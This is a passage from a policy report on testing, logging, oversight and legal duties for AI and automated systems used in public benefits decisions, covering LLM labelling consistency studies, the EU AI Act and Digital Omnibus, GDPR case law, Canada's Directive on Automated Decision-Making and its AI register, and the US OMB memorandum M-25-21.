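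Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested the idea on finance questions with established answers, most of them from professional exams. They reworded, reordered and translated the questions for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Of the models' wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across these variations. Keeping only consistent answers reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the errors were among the answers kept. Using a second supplier's model helps less than one might hope, because the two models shared 159 consistent errors, whereas about 45 would be expected if their mistakes were independent.

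### Which answers reach a reviewer

British guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers. Yorke tried a simple rule of this kind, which flagged any answer whose extracted probability was below 0.99. Under the default version, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers, and 83.6% of the unflagged answers matched the human label. Reviewers who read only the flagged answers would have seen roughly two-thirds of the mismatches.

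The same rule flagged 41.0% of answers under one version and 0.9% under another, which asked the model to reason step by step. The lower figure is about 11 answers out of 1,200, although nearly a third of the labels did not match. An office using either version could say that a person reviews uncertain answers.

The 0.9% may be largely a measurement fault. When a model reasons first, Yorke's procedure may read the probability before the final answer. The result is therefore poor evidence that reasoning makes models overconfident, but an office could easily make the same mistake. The experiment included no reviewers, so it cannot show whether they would have corrected the flagged answers. Allegheny's staff were much better at catching some errors than others.

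Asking a model for its confidence does not solve the problem. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4, judge whether 3,000 tweets were offensive or hateful. A model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would repeat its own label than of whether people would agree with that label. Presenting the same tweets six at a time lowered average confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 percentage points. An office should therefore also have staff check a random sample of unflagged answers, as the DWP does with requests for advances.

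### Do newer models have the same problem?

GPT-4o is an old model, and Yorke tested it on one task, so the exact percentages will not carry over to a system bought today. Some newer models give almost identical answers when a prompt is repeated. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 out of 1 for consistency over ten identical runs, but GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.60 on one of the study's two questions.

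The finding that results depend on the setup has held up better. Reiter and colleagues found median agreement of 0.91 when they repeated a task unchanged, and 0.76 when they changed its design, for example by asking about hate speech separately. The share of the same tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design. *Brittlebench* (2026) also found that changes in wording affect leading models much as they affect smaller ones. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on a standard test by about 2%.

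The strongest models are much more accurate, but their remaining errors tend to repeat. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions in groups of four close variants. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. On average, they got all 16 attempts right, four for each variant, in 85.8% of the groups. A model that failed at random 3% of the time would do so in only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of groups. The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions, and repeated runs would not expose them. Most of these questions involved reading images, so the results are weaker evidence about sorting text.

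Open-ended summaries vary far more, which matters for tools like Consult. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, asked eight leading models for the main themes in the same customer feedback. They measured the change between two runs as:

theme churn = 1 − 2 × shared themes / total themes in both lists

Two lists of five themes that share two have a churn score of 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The most stable model that met the researchers' reliability threshold, Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.62. Giving Claude Opus 4.8 stored themes and labels to work from cut its churn from 0.77 to 0.10. The researchers were testing their own production system and measured only stability, so a stored label could be wrong every time. Still, a fixed list of themes is a low-effort precaution for an office that wants to compare one month with the next.

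### What 37 documents ask for

Yorke then examined 19 British and 18 EU documents to see what public bodies are expected to check. Both sets call for monitoring, testing before use, and retesting after a change, but they mostly let the public body or the supplier choose the measure and the pass mark. A guide by six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, and the UK testing framework recommends looking for inconsistent answers to similar prompts. Neither specifies how much variation is too much. None of the passages Yorke cites addresses how dropping disputed cases raises accuracy.

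The sample excludes drafts and unofficial pages and does not include the operating model, so British guidance looks slightly vaguer than it is. But a minimum accuracy requirement would not have revealed the changing labels. Yorke coded the documents with AI help and checked every entry, but reports no comparison with a second human coder, which is a slight weakness in a study of whether labels can be trusted.

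Yorke proposes a short assurance record to fill the gap. Applied to the default version, it might read:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use, and why errors matter | Counting the topics MPs raise; errors could misdirect officials' attention |
| Model and configuration | GPT-4o, exact version unknown; topic descriptions, coding rule, six examples |
| Test cases and exclusions | 1,200 questions from 1997 to 2008, with rare topics over-represented; one excluded from comparisons between versions |
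| Results | 69.6% match human labels; 5.4% change over five runs; 24.3% differ between versions; 191 shared mismatches; top two topics can swap |
| Review rule, assessor and triggers | Review scores below 0.99 (36.0% of answers); no assessor or trigger named |
| Not tested | Reviewers' decisions; effects on real public services |

Nobody has tested whether such a record improves decisions, but an office that had done the tests could fill in most of it with little work. The last row is useful because without it an auditor could assume that a test the record doesn't mention was passed. The record describes the whole system, however, so a person whose letter went to the wrong team would learn how often labels change but not whether theirs did. An office could find out by running a second version on each letter and storing both labels, which would roughly double its model use.

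## European Union: the AI Act's rules before and after a system enters use

Like most of the documents in Yorke's survey, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 largely leaves the choice of measures and pass marks to public bodies and their suppliers. But it makes testing, logging and monitoring legal duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess whether people qualify for public benefits. Most of these duties don't bind a benefits office yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

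The Act divides obligations between a provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a benefits office a model that estimates whether applicants qualify for housing support, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. If the office had built the model for itself, as Amsterdam did, it would be both.

### Which benefit systems the Act covers

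Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A provider can decide that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that sorts scanned letters by form number would probably be exempt on this ground. The provider must document its reasons and register the system. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so the housing-support model remains high-risk. Fraud models are harder to classify, since Annex III mentions eligibility and reclaiming benefits but not choosing whom to investigate.

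The Act also covers only AI systems. It defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", as quoted in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would very likely fall outside the Act, and Australia's aged-care tool probably would too. This is a serious gap for benefits, where fixed rules can do as much damage as machine learning, although data protection law covers both.

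### Before the first application

The housing-support model would go through five steps:

1. The company tests the model against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. It writes technical documentation covering the design, the data, the test results and a plan for monitoring the model in use.
2. It carries out a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. If the model passes, the company signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, as a toymaker does.
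3. It registers the model in an EU database.
4. The office assesses how using the model could affect people's fundamental rights, and sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act.
5. The office registers its own use of the model. It may not use a model that the company has failed to register.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, the provider of a benefits system does the conformity assessment itself, with no outside body involved. *Annex VI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out this "internal control" procedure. The provider checks its quality management system, compares its documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the documentation.

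The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. The provider declares the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the office using it has to decide whether that is good enough. The UK operating model's 92% floor for benefits triage is crude, but anyone can tell when a service has dropped below it.

*Article 27*, in the European Commission's text, requires the office to describe six things in the rights assessment: how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what it will do if those risks materialise, including how people can complain. The office has to update the assessment when any of these changes, so it is a little more than a one-off approval. But the office doesn't have to address whether it should be scoring applicants at all, the question Amsterdam's council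 of benefit recipients asked. The regulator receives the results but does not have to approve them.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum that countries can exceed, while providers' duties are the same across the EU so that AI products can circulate freely. On this reading, a country could require its benefits offices to consult claimants before launching a system, but it couldn't require every company to submit its model to an outside assessor. An office could still make independent test results a condition of buying the model.

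### Should providers assess themselves?

The objection to self-assessment is that a company with money at stake sets its own thresholds, judges its own results and later decides whether a change is big enough to need a new assessment. If a public body builds its own system, the same organisation also writes the rights assessment. The Dutch audits suggest that organisations are not good at policing themselves. Some of the algorithms that failed lacked a bias check or a privacy assessment, omissions their owners could easily have noticed.

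Self-assessments also have no fixed expiry date, so a company that assesses itself can rely on the same assessment until it substantially changes the system. Under the Act, a certificate from an outside assessor lasts at most four years for a use listed in Annex III, after which the provider needs a new one.

The Act's drafters, however, argued that outside assessment should start small because professional certifiers know product safety but have little experience of systems like these. This was still a fair point in 2026. The Omnibus lists codes for the kinds of AI that authorised outside assessors, called notified bodies, can cover. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems have their own codes. Outside assessors are also not fully independent, because the provider chooses and pays them. In Amsterdam, Deloitte approved the welfare project, but the city's own tests found the bias.

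Self-assessment is therefore defensible if a regulator checks enough of the results. Regulators will have strong powers, including access to documentation, test data and, in some cases, source code, but it is much less clear whether they will have enough staff to use them. The European Parliament and Council cited countries' delays in setting up these authorities as one reason for the postponement. Each country also decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

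For benefits systems, the critics of self-assessment have the better case, because a claimant can't apply to another benefits office the way a business that distrusts a supplier's self-assessment can buy from another supplier. There might not be enough assessors for full outside certification of every system, but a smaller requirement, such as an independent test of accuracy and bias on the office's own past cases, would still help a great deal. The Commission can extend outside assessment, in whole or in part, to benefits systems without a new Act. It first has to consider whether there are enough assessors and how well internal control is working, and it won't have much evidence about internal control until regulators have inspected some systems.

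### Logs that may disappear before the appeal

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists the minimum contents of the logs, such as the time of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the match. It has no such list for benefits systems, so a benefits log could satisfy the Act without containing all five fields that the Allegheny researchers needed, especially as the official's action is usually stored in a different system.

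The company and the office must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Suppose the model scores an application on 3 March, the office refuses it on 20 March, and the appeal reaches a tribunal in November. If the office kept logs only for the minimum period, it could have deleted the log of that score in early September.

Six months is too short for benefits, and an office would struggle to argue that it suits the purpose. But data protection law bars the office from keeping personal data longer than necessary, so the sensible course is to set a longer period in advance and justify it by how long appeals and audits take.

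The company has to keep the technical documentation for ten years from the system's launch, so the duty can end while the system is still running. An auditor reviewing a decision a year later might have the documentation of how the model was supposed to work but no record of what it did.

### Oversight, monitoring and the duty to stop

The company has to design the model so that officials can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the office has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A tool like Australia's, whose results assessors can't change, would have trouble meeting these requirements if it counted as AI. But nobody has to measure whether overrides improve decisions, and overrides didn't do so for most of the bail judges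 discussed earlier.

The company has to collect and analyse data on the model's performance for as long as the model is in use. It depends on the office for much of this data, because the office knows what happened to the applicants. The office monitors the model according to the company's instructions and passes relevant information back to the company. If the instructions don't mention a control group, the office does not have to check any applications at random.

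The Omnibus made it easier to monitor systems for bias. Since July 2026, both the company that provides a system and the office that uses it may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. They may do so only where this is strictly necessary and other data won't do, and they must delete the data afterwards. Before that, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Public bodies often say they can't test for racial bias because they lack the data, as the DWP did. The new rule weakens that excuse within the EU, although it doesn't require anyone to run the test.

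If the office has reason to think that using the model as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the company and the regulator without undue delay and suspend the model. This legal duty to stop is a strength of the Act, but the lack of a numerical threshold weakens it. An office that finds a gap between groups like the one in Amsterdam's pilot still has to decide for itself whether the gap is reason enough.

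The Act has a separate procedure for serious incidents, which include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights. The office has to tell the company immediately, then the regulator. The company has to report to the regulator within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died, or two for a widespread infringement across several countries. Unlawful discrimination by the housing-support model should count as a serious incident, but a batch of wrong refusals that broke only national benefit law might not, however many people it affected.

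### When a change requires a new assessment

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts. Either one means a new conformity assessment. As examples, the European Commission's text of *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture, if it may affect compliance. Applied to the housing-support model, the definition works roughly like this:

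| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The model keeps learning from new claims, within limits the company set and assessed before launch | No |
| The company retrains the model without having planned to, and it becomes less accurate for older applicants | Yes, if the model may no longer meet the requirements |
| A supplier replaces the language model inside the system | Probably, unless the company planned for it |
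| The office starts using the scores to choose people for fraud checks | Yes, because the purpose has changed |
| Parliament lowers the savings limit and nobody updates the model | No |
| A recession brings in a different mix of applicants | No |

The exception for planned changes is reasonable, because without it a company would have to repeat the paperwork every time a model learned something. But a vague plan could cover almost any change. A useful plan would state what may change, by how much, and which test results would put a new version outside the plan. The company is also the first to judge whether a change counts.

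The cases in the last two rows are a bigger problem because the definition covers only changes to the system, so the Act relies on monitoring instead. A company that has reason to think the model no longer meets the requirements has to fix, disable or withdraw it. But a company that doesn't monitor the model will have no such reason, and the old assessment will stay valid.

In the fraud-check example, the office changed the system's purpose, so it becomes the provider and takes on the company's duties. The same happens if an official sets up a general-purpose chatbot to judge eligibility. The original company then has to cooperate, and the Omnibus specifies that this includes documentation, known limitations and access for testing. However, the company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The office would then have a provider's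 duties without the information needed to carry them out.

### Who gets which record

| Record | Company | Benefits office | Regulator | Claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Writes it | Gets instructions for use | Can demand it | Doesn't see it |
| Entry in the EU database | Registers the model | Registers its use | Can read it | Can read it |
| Rights assessment | May contribute | Writes it | Gets the results | Can read a summary |
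| Logs | Keeps those it controls | Keeps those it controls | Can demand them | Doesn't see them |
| Serious incident report | Sends it | Alerts the others | Receives it | Doesn't see it |
| Explanation of a decision | May contribute | Gives it | Not involved | Can ask for it |

The regulator can get nearly everything, while the claimant can get very little. Some of this difference is justified, since logs contain other people's data and claimants don't need a company's quality manual. The office must tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. That is more than DWP claimants get when the Advances model flags them, although a standard sentence on the application form might be enough to satisfy this duty.

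Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also see the records. The original Act let them request documents directly, but since the Omnibus they have to go through the market surveillance authority, which collects anything it doesn't already hold from the company or the office. The European Parliament and Council stress that these bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws. The extra step will slow down those that have no such powers.

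### Complaints and explanations

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act gave individuals no rights, according to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024). The final version includes two rights that a claimant might use.

Article 85 lets anyone complain to the market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think somebody has broken the Act. The authority takes complaints into account in its supervision, but it does not have to rule on the person's case and cannot award them housing support, so a claimant still needs the ordinary appeal to get the refusal overturned. If forty people complained about the same model, however, one authority would have all forty complaints and the power to demand the logs, a combination Robodebt's tribunals lacked.

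Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, the office has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions made by officials on the basis of a system's output, so the office can't avoid it by having somebody sign off each refusal. It has several limits:

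- It applies only to the high-risk uses in Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure.
- The decision has to have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person has to consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A flag that merely delays a payment may not qualify.
- National or EU law can make exceptions, for example to protect fraud investigations.
- It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

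The article also sets no deadline for an explanation, and the person has to ask for one, whereas online platforms in the EU have to send a statement of reasons whenever they remove somebody's post. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must let people "effectively challenge" decisions. That is the right test, but the article doesn't include it, so an office could explain the model's role clearly without giving the claimant anything to dispute.

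### When a score is itself a decision

Data protection law offers claimants more, but as written it does so only for decisions made solely by a computer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects, with three exceptions. The exception relevant to a benefits office applies when a law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards. Offices whose process ended with an official used to assume that Article 22 did not apply to them.

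In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that assumption much less safe. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scored them. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court reasoned that this would leave the person without an explanation of the score, because the lender couldn't explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would owe no explanation if it had decided nothing. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

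The case involved two separate companies, so it is less certain how the ruling applies to an office that both scores applicants and decides. However, European data protection guidance had already warned that token human involvement doesn't count, which is consistent with the ruling. An office will find it hard to argue that its officials decide independently if they refuse 98 of every 100 applicants whom the model scores as ineligible, but it has a good case if they refuse 60. The court set no percentage, and a high one isn't conclusive, because officials may have examined each file properly and agreed with the model. Besides helping to improve the model, a log of overrides may be the best evidence of whether a human really made the decisions.

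### What an explanation must contain

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what people can ask to be told about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that this means a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

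Suppose an applicant needs a score of 50 from the housing-support model but gets 41, based on recorded savings of €11,000. The office reruns the model with savings of €9,000 and gets 55. It can now tell the applicant that the savings figure made the difference, and an applicant who has €9,000 can correct the record with a bank statement. This explanation is far more useful than a list of "leading factors", but it does not show whether the savings rule is fair or lawful, which may be what the applicant wants to dispute.

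The office can produce this explanation only if it has kept the inputs and the model version it used. An office that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to answer a later request. If the system runs on a language model, the office should also repeat the test several times to check that the different answer is due to the savings.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, but the court ruled that a company can't refuse on that ground alone. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right. An office whose supplier won't reveal how a model works should expect the same treatment.

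The GDPR and the AI Act should fit together fairly well. A claimant can use the GDPR where the score effectively decides the case. Article 86 of the AI Act should cover cases where an official makes their own decision with the model's help, once there are systems for it to apply to.

### The postponement and the systems already in use

The Omnibus postponed the rules on classifying systems as high-risk, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. It did not postpone the right in Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The right is probably of little use to claimants for now, because it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027.

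If a provider lawfully put a system on the market or into service before the December 2027 date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a later deadline, the end of 2030, for AI components of the EU's own large-scale databases.

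The extra time covers a whole type and model of system. If one office starts using the housing-support model in November 2027, another could buy the same model in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply, provided the design hasn't changed. This avoids two legal regimes for identical software. It also gives companies a good reason to launch their models before the deadline and then avoid changing them, even when they need retraining.

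The European Parliament and Council blamed the postponement partly on late technical standards. Once the EU has published the reference for a harmonised standard, a provider that follows the standard can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. By late 2025, a draft European standard on quality management, including monitoring after launch, was out for comment, and an international standard on AI logging was in preparation. The provider of a benefits system can assess itself with or without such standards, so until they arrive it has to decide for itself what counts as adequate logging.

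The Omnibus also made the template for monitoring plans voluntary. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template, which the lawmakers say will let providers tailor their plans. If it publishes then, providers will have three months before the duties begin, and the plan is part of the documentation they must finish before launch. Without a binding template, companies may also measure different things, which would make their plans harder for regulators to compare.

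## Canada and the United States: standing rules for government agencies

Canada has required federal departments to assess their automated decision systems since April 2020, more than seven years before the EU's duties for benefits offices are due to begin. The United States gave its agencies until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards around their riskiest AI or stop using it. Both sets of rules are instructions from the centre of government to its own agencies, so each government can change its rules quickly but also has to enforce them against itself.

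### What the Canadian directive covers

The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) applies to systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. Showing an officer a score or a summary counts as support, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive therefore applies even when an official makes the final decision.

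The directive also covers systems that apply fixed rules if they replace or assist human judgement. Australia's aged-care tool, which probably falls outside the EU's AI Act, would very likely be covered because it classifies applicants. Systems that only automate calculations are exempt, but this exemption should not cover Robodebt. Although dividing by 26 is a calculation, treating the average as proof of what someone earned in a given fortnight replaced an official's judgement about evidence.

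The directive applies to about 97 institutions. It does not cover national security systems or the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefit as well as collecting taxes. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them.

### A score out of 169

Before launch, the department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The current version, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their points, the department takes 15% off the risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level:

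- Level I, little or no impact: up to 25%
- Level II, moderate: 26% to 50%
- Level III, high: 51% to 75%
- Level IV, very high: 76% and above

For example, a system with 49 risk points scores 29%, which puts it at Level II. If it also earns 62 points for safeguards, its risk score falls to 41.65, or 25%, and it drops to Level I.

The level determines what else the department has to do:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Levels III and IV |
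|---|---|---|---|
| Review by qualified experts | No | Yes | Yes, and stricter at Level IV |
| Notice that a system is involved | No | Yes, in plain language | Yes, in plain language |
| Who may decide | The system alone | The system alone | An official makes the final decision |
| Explanation | A general one, published | With each refusal | With each refusal |

The UK's risk tiers depend largely on which description a team thinks fits its service. A points system leaves less room for argument, although the department still answers the questions itself. If a team doesn't know the answer to a question, it has to choose the option with the lowest score. That is suitably cautious for questions about safeguards but plainly wrong for questions about risk, where a team lowers its system's impact level by not finding out the answer.

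### One benefit model, two assessments

Employment Insurance is Canada's main unemployment benefit. When new information arrives about a claim, such as a late record from an employer, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. There have been about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department built a model that predicts whether each one would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It can then close the "no change" cases and let officers work on the rest.

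The department published two assessments of what looks like the same model or a close successor. The first, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a project to classify recalculations, came out at 27 points and Level II. The second, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for "Machine Learning Workload", used a newer questionnaire and came out at 30 points and Level I. These answers account for the difference:

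| Question | First assessment | Second assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Is the area under intense public scrutiny, or often in court? | Yes: 3 | No: 0 |
| What is the system's role? | Replaces a human decision: 3 | Partial automation: 2 |
| Does it interface with other IT systems? | No: 0 | Yes: 4 |
| What if the department doesn't deploy it? | Not asked | Slower or less efficient service: 2 |
| Effect on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy? | Not asked | Little or none: 1 |
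| All other answers | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 27 | 30 |

The score rose from 27 to 30 points, but the level fell from II to I because the newer questionnaire had a higher maximum score. That maximum was 126 in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 scoring table, so 30 points was 24%. The earlier maximum must have been below 108, because 27 points was above the 25% threshold for Level II.

The model moved from Level II to Level I because the department no longer said that unemployment benefits were under intense scrutiny. If it had kept that answer, the second score would have been 33 points, or 26%, and the model would have stayed at Level II, which required an expert review and a public notice. At Level I, the department had to provide only a published, general explanation.

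An expert reviewer would have had plenty to question in these assessments. The second assessment describes the model as interfacing with other IT systems and, a few pages later, as a closed system with no connection to any other. It uses the same paragraph about easing officers' workload to answer six questions, including why the effect on people's rights would be small. Both assessments answer "no" to the question of whether the clients, who are claiming unemployment benefit, are particularly vulnerable.

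The accuracy figure also needs explaining. According to the first assessment, the chance of a change is around 10%, and the model identifies "no change" claims with 90% accuracy. If 10% of all recalculations lead to a change, the department could close them all without a model and be right 90% of the time. Both figures may instead describe only the claims that the model would close. The model could then still be useful, but about 10,000 of every 100,000 closed claims would have the wrong benefit rate. For claimants who should have received more, the department estimated a median loss of C$300 and an average loss of C$900, which it classed as "little to no impact".

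The records would serve an auditor fairly well. The department reports that it logs every recommendation, the exact version of the model behind it and any override. Officers check some of the "no change" claims at random, which should reveal how many the model gets wrong. A claimant gets much less, because the system can't produce reasons. An officer will redo the recalculation if the claimant asks about the file, but at Level I nobody has to tell the claimant that a model was involved.

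### Duties after launch

The department has to monitor the system's outcomes on a schedule, tell people how they can challenge a decision, and publish information on how well the system works. It also has to review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The department chooses the schedule, though the guidance suggests more frequent reviews for Levels III and IV and for systems that affect many people.

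Under the guide to the directive's scope, a department needs a new assessment when it upgrades what the system can do, applies it to a different population or uses it for another service. Security patches don't require one, and neither does retraining that doesn't significantly affect how the model works. The department judges what is significant. For the benefit model, it would be safer to test every retrained version on old claims and base that judgment on the results.

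The directive also addresses a problem the Dutch auditors found with the passport photo checker, whose owner didn't know what the supplier's software was doing. Under the 2023 text, departments must keep every released version of a supplier's software, and the government retains the right to test it and bring in outside auditors.

The latest version of the directive dates from 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger testing, monitoring and senior accountability among the changes. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from November 2024, proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides, and use them to find and correct problems. Such a duty would have required Centrelink to act on its 76 tribunal rulings. The draft also proposed that ways to challenge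 a decision be "timely, effective, and easy to access".

There is little evidence that departments comply. People consulted for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* complained that periodic reviews were inconsistent, and the Secretariat planned to check compliance with the transparency rules through its general assessments of how departments are managed. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, law professor Teresa Scassa writes that the impact assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal "and some are". The portal also doesn't show whether departments keep them up to date. On the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, the entry for a model that sorts visa applications dates from January 2022 and was changed in January 2025, but the change could have been anything from a full review to a corrected link.

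### The federal AI register

A complete list of systems would make it possible to count the missing assessments. In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first AI register, which lists 409 systems from 42 institutions. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), the register shows Canadians where and how the government uses AI, and helps departments plan and avoid duplicating work.

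The register lists each system's purpose, developer, status and data sources, and whether users are notified. Scassa recommends adding links to the impact assessments and information on human oversight and results, such as whether a system has reduced a backlog or generated complaints. Without the links, an outsider has to match hundreds of entries to assessments by hand and work out which systems needed an assessment.

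In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry in the register and concluded that it offers "visibility without contestability". They found that 86% of the systems are for internal use, and that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes. About a quarter of the entries don't specify the system's data. The border agency's entry for a tool that flags high-risk travellers lists 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system's. A traveller can learn from the entry that the tool exists, but this does little to help them dispute a flag.

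The researchers studied the entries, not the systems, so a department may train its staff well but not mention it in its entry. One researcher did the first coding and the other three then discussed it, but they didn't measure how often two coders would agree. Anyone can check, however, that the entries have no field for appeals or error rates. The label "internal" is also a poor guide to whether a system affects the public. Staff use the Employment Insurance model, for example, but its mistakes cost claimants money.

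The criticism is a little harsh, because the government assembled the register from existing documents and described it as an early version for consultation. Telling people how to challenge a decision is also the role of the directive, not the register. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should read all of a government's rules for a class of systems together, and separate an agency's duties from rights that a person can invoke. Reading the rules together doesn't change the conclusion much for the Employment Insurance model. The register discloses the model and the assessment describes it, but the claimant still gets no notice.

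The first version of the register fell short of the government's open government plan, which called for it to cover how each model was trained, how departments measure success and what they do about bias. The second version is due by the end of 2026. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* listed it as "Not started" in December 2025, only days after the first version came out.

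### The American memorandum

The US rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run, issued it in April 2025. The memorandum replaced a similar one from the Biden administration and merged two categories, AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, into a single "high-impact" category.

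Under the OMB memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, as quoted in Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. This test is narrower than Canada's, which a summary on an officer's screen is enough to meet. An agency with a model like the DWP's could argue that the caseworker's own review is the principal basis for refusing an advance and that the model only selects which requests are reviewed, though a claimant whose payment is delayed by the review might disagree.

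For high-impact AI, an agency has to:

- test the system before using it
- assess its impact, including on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- monitor its performance and any harmful effects for as long as it is in use
- train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight and fail-safes
- offer a consistent way to appeal, and a way for users to give feedback

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains.

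When high-impact AI isn't performing "at an appropriate level", OMB requires the agency to have a plan to discontinue it until it complies. If the agency can't reduce the risks properly, it must permanently stop using the system. This is a clearer duty to stop than anything in the 2023 text of Canada's directive, which leaves the consequences of non-compliance to the Treasury Board. However, the agency decides what an "appropriate level" means, as the term has no numeric threshold.

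The new memorandum, issued after the change of administration, kept the requirements for inventories of AI systems, human oversight and appeals. It dropped the 2024 version's duties to tell people that an agency had used AI and to let them opt out. Gaikwad and colleagues note the contrast between keeping the inventories and dropping the duty to tell people.

### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had a year to comply, and most of the practices had already been in the Biden memorandum of March 2024. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done shortly after 3 April 2026. The results varied a great deal:

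| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact systems in use; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Declared its one high-impact system compliant; paused or ended any use that fell short |
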